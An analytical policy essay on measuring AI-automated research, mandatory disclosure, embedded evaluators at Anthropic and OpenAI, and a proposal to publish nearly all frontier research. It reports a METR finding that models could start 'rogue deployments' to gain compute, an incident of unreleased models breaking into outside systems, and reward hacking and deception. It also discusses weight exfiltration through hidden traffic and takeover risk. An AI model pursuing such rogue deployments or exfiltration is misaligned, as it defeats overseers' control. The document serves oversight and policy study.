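Chan and colleagues work through an example with β = 1.01 and λ = 1.40, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

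The result is very sensitive to r. The next table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and sets β to 1.

| r | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterward, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.9 years | About one-sixth |
| 1.0 | 3.4 years | The same |
| 1.2 | 2.1 years | 3.5 times |
| 1.4 | 1.4 years | 12 times |
| 1.9 | 10 months | 274 times |

Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the data are consistent with both an explosion and a gradual slowdown.

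The estimates have known biases. Companies were also using much more compute in the years they cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from that compute, which would make r look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make r look too low. The model leaves out practical delays. In the example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Progress could continue at that speed only if companies found most of their gains without training a new model from scratch.

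Ho and Whitfill had to estimate research labor from the number of people publishing papers in each subfield. Companies could supply much better data. When growth is steady, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labor. Suppose efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year while the number of published authors doubles once. An outsider would calculate an r of 1.4. If company records showed that the research workforce, counting AI agents, had actually doubled twice a year, r would be 1.4 ÷ 2, or 0.7, and the forecast would change from an explosion to a slowdown.

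The most useful records would show how a company divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for AI agents doing research. These are similar to the compute shares and capital share that Chan and colleagues proposed in March. Regulators would also need to know whether experiments must grow as models grow. If so, a shortage of compute could prevent an intelligence explosion even if r is high. Competitors would also value these records, which show how much a company gets from each dollar of research.

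### Who should receive the numbers

Chan and colleagues favor standardized reports to governments and outside auditors, and suggest that policymakers consider making them mandatory. The reports would cover research bottlenecks, the extent of automation, the pace of progress and oversight of internal AI. Pachocki and Clark, who co-wrote the proposal, are senior people at two companies that would have to comply. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues suggested that governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

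Industry averages would protect companies' secrets but could hide a jump in automation at one company, which is what the government most needs to see. If one of five companies went from automating 20% of its research to 80% while the others stayed at 20%, the average would rise only to 32%. Officials should therefore get each company's figures, even if the public gets only the average.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants companies to publish far more, including the scale of tasks they delegate to AI, how often people review the work, and the gap between public and internal models. It argues that most frontier companies already understand the general technical trends, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial concerns. But it opposes requiring these metrics by law. It wants employees and industry bodies to press companies to publish them, and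 would reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the documents that describe how models should behave.

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called for mandatory disclosure. Unlike under IFP's approach, a company couldn't stop reporting when its numbers became embarrassing or alarming. Voluntary reports are likely to be most detailed when progress is slow enough to discuss comfortably, or impressive enough to advertise. But under a mandate, a legislature might choose metrics that soon become obsolete, as has happened with training compute.

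ARI has the better argument for at least a few figures. Anthropic has already published the share of its R&D work that AI leads, so that number can't be too dangerous to release. A law could require every frontier developer to report the same figure, using one definition, along with the size of the gap between its public and internal models. An agency could update the definitions. Developers could give the breakdown of compute and spending to auditors rather than publishing it, which would keep the most useful trade secrets from rivals. These rules would mostly affect companies that now publish very little.

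### When a number crosses a line

Under a reporting law, officials learn how automated a company's research is, but someone must still decide how much automation is too much. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not define the pace or say what should trigger a slowdown. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set levels at which its published metrics would trigger limits. They also cite a survey in which one AI researcher complained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

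IFP proposes that CAISI write thresholds and responses in advance, with advice from companies and outside experts. If a company crossed a threshold, officials would consider how to shift researchers and compute away from automated research and toward safety work, protection against misuse, or wider use of existing AI. IFP does not think current automation justifies such a shift. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues list possible responses that include limiting how much capabilities can grow in a given period, isolating automated research from the internet, and pausing particular work in data centers. They warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favors.

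According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without people. A speed limit needs a trusted measure of speed, but METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. A court would probably hesitate to uphold a shutdown on that evidence alone.

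Bodkin and colleagues would use a different test. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause that research and any release that depended on it until they could. A failed audit would give officials a clear reason to intervene, and companies would find it hard to pass the test by choosing a favorable definition. But the test doesn't measure speed, so a company could pass every audit while its models improved faster than the rest of society could adapt.

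Quarterly reports may also be too infrequent. At Anthropic, the ratio of AI-led work to other work grew about 35-fold in the five months from March to August. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, but if that ratio kept growing at the same rate, the share of AI-led work would rise from 26% to about 75% in the next three months. A government that set a threshold of 50% might not learn that a company had crossed it until the company was far past it. Monthly reports would help, as would a duty to report within days of crossing the threshold.

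The first consequence of crossing a threshold should probably be an inspection. Companies would have less reason to relabel work or rig a test to avoid an inspection than to avoid a pause, and inspectors could find out whether the reported number reflected a real change. Stronger measures could follow if they found that research was accelerating and staff could no longer oversee it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be hard to use at that stage, since it requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Inspections would also require staff and funding. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184, and the center currently has no permanent leader.

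## What companies disclose without a legal duty

Anthropic published the share of its research that AI leads, and OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, though no law required either disclosure. If companies keep disclosing this much by choice, a legal duty might add little except paperwork. Some evidence of how far they will go now comes from Stanford University, which has scored companies on their openness since 2023, and from Anthropic and OpenAI, which began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices in 2026.

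### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton designed the scoring system. Its 100 indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labor, compute), the model itself (capabilities, limitations, risks) and how people use it after release.

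A company earns each point by disclosing a particular fact about its flagship model. One newer indicator covers how the company acquired its training data, for instance by crawling the web, licensing data or generating it with other models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* says that OpenAI described some methods but did not make clear exactly which ones it used.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Notable scores |
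|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Best 54, worst 12 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | AI21 Labs up 50 points, OpenAI up 1 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM 95; Meta down from 60 to 31; Mistral down from 55 to 18 |

All eight companies scored in both of the first two editions improved, by 19 points on average. For the second edition, the team asked companies to submit reports, and some probably disclosed facts they had never bothered to publish. OpenAI gained only one point, which suggests that asking has little effect once a company has decided to keep something secret.

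The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, with scores around 75, 35 and 15. Aigazine reports that IBM scored 95, partly because it gave outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta's score roughly halved, and AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Mistral's fell by 37 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that companies are most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

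The lower average overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators, made several old ones stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. If those four averaged 20 points, the other nine averaged

(13 × 40 − 4 × 20) ÷ 9 ≈ 49,

and about half of the 18-point fall could come from the choice of companies. Drops as large as Meta's and Mistral's are harder to explain away.

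The index also measures only part of what matters for judging how near AGI is. IBM is not among the companies closest to AGI, so readers learn little about the frontier from its 95 points. Because the index covers flagship models, a company could in principle score 100 without mentioning a stronger model that it used only internally.

### The gaps that governments left

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a 2024 paper by Bommasani, Klyman and other members of the index's team, compared the 100 indicators with six major government policies and found that 57 of the indicators appeared in none of the policies. Three of the policies were voluntary codes, from Canada, the G7 and the White House. Another was an early version of Beyer's transparency bill, which matched 20 indicators. Only the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order were mandatory. The AI Act matched 30 indicators, and Biden's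 order matched five.

Trump has since revoked Biden's order, one of the two mandatory policies. The other is the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models the European Commission can now enforce. Beyer's new bill is still in committee. Three state laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments. These laws mostly concern risks and safeguards, which several of the 2024 policies already covered. Those policies rarely covered data, labor and compute, and the state laws don't require companies to publish information about them either, so many of the 57 gaps probably remain.

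Some of the gaps, such as who labeled a company's training data, matter little to a legislature that wants to follow progress toward AGI. But it does need precise rules on reporting test results, and Bommasani and colleagues found the policies vague about this. They cited Google's published comparison of its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Google had prompted Gemini with 32 worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4's score came from five examples and a standard prompt, so the two scores were not directly comparable.

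### How METR works inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually can't check what a company discloses about itself. An embedded evaluator can check more because the company gives this outside assessor employee-like access to its models, staff and records. Until recently, most outside testers received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors its models everywhere it uses them.

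In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. The arrangement works roughly as follows:

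1. Anthropic gives six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
2. The team examines non-public information and decides what it thinks of the risks.
3. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it can't veto publication.
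4. METR publishes its findings.

METR's assessment of automated research shows what a stay of this kind can produce, although nine of its eleven weeks came before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

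The public knows how heavily Anthropic redacted the assessment because METR had the right to disclose redactions and to say whether any findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence was withheld, but they still have to trust METR's conclusions.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges says that accountants with ties this close would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

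METR's record is evidence that it does not go easy on Anthropic. In May 2026, METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported the conclusion of one section. For the later assessment, Anthropic gave METR free tokens for running models but did not pay it. Donations fund METR's work, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

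Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisor away after a critical report, but Anthropic could end METR's access. That would hurt its reputation somewhat, but the company could weigh that harm against whatever METR was about to find.

Anthropic also has a paid evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would be better because an evaluator with that much future business at stake has a reason to please its client.

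### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate subject:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** looks for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and sets its own priorities within that run.
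- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, checks how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.
- **Goodfire** analyzes the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish some findings.

These subjects do not include the speed of OpenAI's research, so even if all four assessors publish everything they plan to, the public will not get an estimate for OpenAI like the one METR made for Anthropic.

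The terms also differ from Anthropic's. The table compares METR's arrangement with Anthropic to the two OpenAI agreements that have the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Ongoing, after an 11-week assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Employee-like, with some limits | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests and records |
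| **Redaction** | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **Delay** | METR published its assessment a week after the stay ended | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one |
| **Veto** | None | OpenAI must formally confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
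| **Independence** | No payment; social ties to company staff | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI approves the embedded staff |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those on internal-only models.

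The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for the public. Suppose embedded evaluators had begun an 11-week assessment of the hypothetical company's model on March 3, when it reached its new capability, and published a week after finishing, as METR did at Anthropic. The public could have read their conclusions on May 26, 16 weeks before the model's release on September 15. Under Transluce's terms, nobody outside the company could have read any results until the release, and they might never have read any if the company had kept the model in-house.

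Outside researchers objected mainly to the limits on talking to staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. An employee who wanted to raise a concern privately would have good reason to stay quiet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

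OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo Research can also say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency", meaning the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work.

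In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September promise of employee-like access. That conclusion seems right. OpenAI says the program fulfills its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but companies pledged there only to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which is easier than giving them employee-like access.

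### METR's report on four companies

Before these arrangements began, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The report examined whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. All four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' step-by-step reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work.

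According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". In a rogue deployment, a model pursues its own goals, such as getting more compute, without the company's permission. The finding means that models could start one on a small scale, not that one had happened or that a company could not have stopped it.

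METR gave each company a private report on that company's models. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could include in the public version, although METR says they had no editorial control. The public version therefore gives the main conclusion but not all the evidence behind it, so readers can't fully compare the four companies.

Still, METR's study was an early warning. About two months later, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and others. METR had described a somewhat different danger, since these models attacked outside organizations, but the break-ins showed that a company could fail to contain its own agents. None of the reporting laws required the study or required the companies or any official to respond to it.

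### Voluntary disclosure compared with a mandate

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. METR's team was at work inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, while Illinois's mandatory audits will not begin until 2028. Voluntary arrangements can also produce more detail. No American law requires anything like METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and METR could make it only because Anthropic shared data that it would not have given to a newspaper. A company may well let evaluators see more if it controls what information is released.

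Voluntary arrangements are also easier to change than laws. OpenAI and Transluce intend to agree on broader access for a second assessment in early 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pointed out that embedded evaluation has no settled standards, so a statute written now might lock in poor ones. But evaluators have begun to write standards themselves. Transluce will use one from the AI Evaluator Forum to document the conditions it worked under, and a legislature could borrow from that standard.

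The main weakness of voluntary disclosure is that a company chooses what to release and to whom. Brinsa showed that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report was firmer than the private one, and readers learned of the difference only because METR had seen both. A company that wants less scrutiny can also decline to take part. METR's report on internal risks covered four companies, and xAI, for example, was not one of them.

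Companies can also stop reporting voluntarily, as social media firms have done. Bommasani and colleagues recount that six technology companies published transparency reports in 2012 and 88 had done so by 2021, after which new voluntary reporting by the major platforms declined steeply. X stopped updating its transparency page. When an EU law then required a report, X had to disclose that it had at most two content moderators whose main language was Polish, compared with more than 2,000 for English.

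The index only partly supports the common view that competition causes such retreats, though OpenAI cited competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Stanford HAI attributes the differences in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. If so, competition does not force every company into secrecy, but what the public can learn depends on the views of a few executives, who may change their minds or leave.

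Companies also face no set penalty for breaking a voluntary promise. Altman promised employee-like access, but OpenAI granted narrower access and drew some critical coverage as a result. California could have enforced the promise under SB 53 if OpenAI had written it into its safety framework, although OpenAI could still have removed it later if it publicly justified the change.

Voluntary disclosure has worked best at companies that already wanted to be open, and a mandate would matter most for the others. A law could let evaluators choose the tests and guarantee them a few rights that METR and Transluce already have, such as reporting which requests a company refused and whether redactions affected their conclusions. It should also let evaluators publish their main conclusions about internal-only models, with technical details removed. Anthropic let METR publish an assessment that drew on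 data about unreleased models, so OpenAI would need a good reason to say it can't do the same.

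## The proposal to publish almost all frontier research

Embedded evaluators see only what a company shows them, and the company can redact what they write. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, goes much further, proposing that nearly all frontier research be published as it happens. The proposal is part of *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that describes what the group thinks governments should do about AI, not what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040.

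Kokotajlo's team gives this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The plan would require companies to publish methods that current laws let them keep secret. The most serious objection to disclosing progress, that it helps rivals, foreign states and covert projects, applies more to this plan than to any reporting law.

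### Four regimes for AI research

The plan sets three conditions for any regime. The United States and China must each be able to check how the other uses its computing power without relying on trust. Model weights must be secure even against the most capable states. The public must keep access to frontier models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading about its test results. The AI Futures Project thinks four regimes could meet these conditions.

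| Regime | What people outside can see | New large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Total research transparency** | Almost all code, documents and experiments | Allowed |
| **Filtered transparency** | Redacted reports approved by both governments | Allowed |
| **Algorithmic security** | Almost nothing except finished models in use | Allowed |
| **A halt to large-scale research** | No such research exists | Banned |

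Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site alongside American and Chinese auditors. They can leave the site, and the group expects them to carry methods out in their heads. Algorithmic security would prevent this by keeping the researchers and auditors inside and cutting off their communication with everyone else. Even written reports would be risky, since someone could hide pieces of a model in them. People outside would have to trust a few auditors they could barely talk to.

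A halt would avoid the problem, since governments would only need to check that nobody was doing large-scale research. The group prefers total research transparency, partly because it doubts that a halt would last.

### Inside the data centers

Total research transparency separates two kinds of data center. Inference data centers would run finished models for customers. Anyone could send a request, but only the output of an approved model could leave the data center. Research data centers would train new models and run experiments. Companies would still own them, but several companies would share each campus, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure every company logged its work.

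The companies log model weights, some training data and some training settings in an internal database that no human can read, not even their own researchers. Code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out go into a second internal database. People outside the campus can't browse this one, but they can request anything in it, for instance by having an AI search it and write a short report. Whatever leaves the campus also goes into a free public database.

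Members of the public could buy computing time on the campus and run experiments on a partly trained model, with the same access as company researchers. Customers' conversations with chatbots would not become public.

The plan treats weights and methods differently because a thief who copies weights has a working model at once. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group's reply to a critic, explains that removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less computing power than training a new model from published code. Methods are also harder to keep secret than weights, because a researcher can remember an idea and explain it to someone else but can't memorize a trillion numbers.

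### One megabyte a second

To protect the weights, the plan limits the data leaving the research data centers to about one megabyte, or 10^6 bytes, a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. Copying it would take

10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A million lines of code averaging 40 characters each take up 40 megabytes and could be sent out in 40 seconds under the cap. The cap therefore barely slows the publication of methods, but makes weights take much longer to steal.

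Still, 11.6 days is not very long. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that copying the weights over the network would take decades. That would be true only of a model hundreds of times larger than this one, because a thief could copy about 630 terabytes in two decades at full speed.

However, a thief could hardly use the whole connection unnoticed, because users would bid for the capacity at auction and anyone could inspect what they sent. The thief would have to hide the weights in ordinary traffic. The theft would take 3.2 years at 1% of the capacity and 32 years at 0.1%. Alexander's estimate is therefore reasonable if inspectors can keep hidden data down to about 0.1% of the traffic. Inspectors would still be needed with the cap in place, but it would give them time to catch a thief.

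The cap would also be weaker if it applied to each campus separately. Thieves at ten campuses that held the same model could each copy a tenth of it and finish in only 28 hours. Finished weights also have to travel to the inference data centers over a much faster connection, which would need separate protection.

### Reasons to publish so much

The AI Futures Project's main reason for the proposal is that it would let outsiders examine companies' safety cases properly. Officials who want advice on an unreleased model now depend heavily on the company that built it, whose employees have a conflict of interest. Rival companies would readily point out each other's recklessness, but they share an interest in avoiding regulation. If the evidence were public, academics and nonprofits could look for mistakes too, and courts and legislators could judge whether a regulator had treated a company fairly.

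*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR employee in Planned Obsolescence, describes the limits that even a favored outsider works under now. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had to tie every question to a specific risk in advance, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss them, and when more people could, they raised many new considerations. During one exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks hiding from his manager how it was going.

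The plan would also weaken the incentive to race for secret methods. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text that people can read, for safety reasons. But a company might get better results from a model with unreadable reasoning, and it may fear that a competitor will build one first. If all research were public, each company could see whether the others were trying. A company that succeeded would immediately have to share the method, so it would gain less from taking the risk.

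Companies would still have some incentive to do research. One commenter on the Alignment Forum said that *AI 2040* neglects the advantage of moving first, since even a few weeks' lead could win customers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that companies do open research partly to build the skills they need to keep up with their field.

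The first version of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, as objecting that such proposals "explicitly seek to neuter commercial incentives and weaken property rights". The group accepted that companies would have less reason to invent new methods but called this "a feature, not a bug", because it wants methods to improve more slowly. But companies would also earn less from inventing methods that make models safer. Regulators would have to replace that incentive, perhaps by requiring better safeguards before allowing a more capable model.

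Another reason is to prevent hidden loyalties, where a company or government secretly trains a model to serve its own interests while the model appears to serve its users. Public training records would make this much harder. But much of the training data would sit in the opaque database, so the group overstates its case when it says total research transparency "basically kills this threat". One of the plan's authors acknowledged in a discussion of the reply to Krier that only AI could audit most of this data. A reader in the same discussion would have preferred access to the weights, since researchers have more techniques for examining a finished model than for spotting a problem in its training data and code.

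The plan is also meant to help rivals catch up. If many companies in many countries had similar models, none of them could easily dominate, and people who distrusted one model could use another. This extends the argument about concentrated power that Ball and Kokotajlo made in 2024. Critics see helping rivals catch up as the plan's main drawback.

### Leaks to covert projects

The group has made what it calls very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each regime. Its guess for total transparency is below 100% because some progress consists of huge datasets, which would stay secret.

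Suppose new methods during the agreement make training eight times as efficient, which is three doublings. If 67% of those doublings leak, a covert project's training becomes about four times as efficient (2^(3 × 0.67)). The table gives the results for each regime, along with a case in which methods improve only twofold.

| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
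|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of progress that leaks** | 67% | 47% | 14% |
| **Covert project's gain if methods improve eightfold** | 4.0 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| **Covert project's gain if methods improve twofold** | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

The group doubts that algorithmic security is achievable, so filtered transparency is the more realistic alternative to total transparency. Compared with filtered transparency, total transparency would make the covert project about 50% more efficient in the eightfold case and about 15% more efficient in the twofold case.

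The group's main response to leaks is to limit the development of new methods so that there is less to leak, as the difference between the two cases illustrates. Most improvement would instead come from more computing power. One author argues in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that computing power, unlike algorithms, does not spread to covert projects.

In a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of secretly building AI better than top human experts before 2040. Even if leaked methods made that compute four times as effective, the project would have the equivalent of only about 13% (4 ÷ 30) of a leading company's earlier compute. The group worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects,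 so it accepts the leaks in exchange for better public scrutiny.

The trade is reasonable if the estimates are roughly right, but it has two weak points. The Alignment Forum reader who raised the first-mover advantage also warned that new methods might make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. Anyone who had already downloaded one could upgrade it without stealing any weights.

The estimates also depend on finding nearly all the world's AI chips. Alexander estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of them. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many of the necessary verification systems don't exist yet, and that either side might use inspections to gather intelligence. The AI Futures Project acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and says its team had different intuitions about them.

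### China and the risk of collapse

The group thinks the deal has about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously degrading before 2040, which is five times its estimate for a successful covert project. The effect of published methods after a collapse therefore matters more than their effect on a covert project.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, examines the case in which companies could research dangerous methods but would have to publish them, and a consortium of governments would decide which ones to ban. The banned methods would accumulate in public, and a country that abandoned the agreement could use them all at once.

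Computing power would make the danger worse. Davidson calculates that the world's AI compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. He uses the group's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

- by 2033, 5^2 = 25 times as fast, so an explosion that would have lasted a year lasts about two weeks
- by 2040, 5^4 = 625 times as fast, so it lasts about 14 hours

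The plan would address this by letting each country destroy the other's data centers if the other cheats. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would give the order, since it would lose its own data centers in return. Even if one did, the published methods would survive. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that making progress reversible was one of the plan's four principles. However, publication is the hardest part of the plan to reverse. For this reason, another commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that governments should prefer policies they can change later.

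In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with models that keep learning after release. Experts everywhere see the results, Americans become alarmed, and the two presidents argue until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes broad public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. One of the plan's authors replied that countries could handle disputes case by case and still be better off than now. But in the 2031 example, any covert project could read about the method before the presidents banned it.

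The United States would give up its lead. The same critic estimated the lead at perhaps eight months in model quality in mid-2026, but was unsure whether it would grow or narrow. It may be larger, since American companies have stronger unreleased models. A lead of a few months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion is near, but would matter much less if progress is steady. People who expect steady progress have little reason to want such a drastic plan.

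Davidson fears that if a race followed a collapse, China would win it and the result could be a global dictatorship. He still sympathizes with the plan, because he thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance. His alternative is to limit computing power and let methods improve slowly. That would make a later explosion less sudden, but secrecy would matter more, because most progress would then be the kind that leaks.

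*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* discusses an older case for openness between rivals. In a 1989 essay, Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy does a country's technology more harm than good in the long run. His argument might reassure a government that expects decades of competition, but not one that fears losing within months.

The politics would be difficult even without the rivalry with China. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike total research transparency. Company employees may be more divided. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who disagrees with parts of the plan but loves its push for transparency. The METR employee expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, because the full version would wipe out companies' "ludicrously valuable IP". One of the plan's authors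 has said that weaker forms of transparency are also consistent with it.

### Safety theater

The AI Futures Project also worries that total transparency could encourage "safety theater". Some safety research makes a company look bad, especially tests that catch its models misbehaving. A company that can't keep the results private may avoid those tests and instead do research that makes it look responsible. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and other companies would see an embarrassing result, so the company would have less reason to avoid the tests.

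Total transparency would partly correct this problem, because outsiders could buy computing time and run the tests that a company had avoided. They could also see from its records whether it had stopped running a test. Ordinary reporting laws give them neither ability. Under California's SB 53, for instance, a company that skips an awkward assessment has less to report. Legislators could reduce the temptation to skip assessments by requiring every company to run certain tests.

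### News of a capability without the method

A company can announce that its model has a new capability without explaining how it built the model. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations, but that openness about source code, science "and possibly capability" could intensify competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A company that used any safety method that slowed it down might then be unable to win the race. Bostrom is right to be less sure about capability, because news of a capability helps a rival much less than the method does.

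The hypothetical company's model took 90 days to train and reached its new capability on March 3. If the company had published its methods, a rival with enough chips and no agreement preventing it from using them could have started its own run by March 3 and finished by June 1, 15 weeks before the September 15 release. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal, the rival would have learned on March 17 only that some company had crossed a threshold, and would still have had to work out how.

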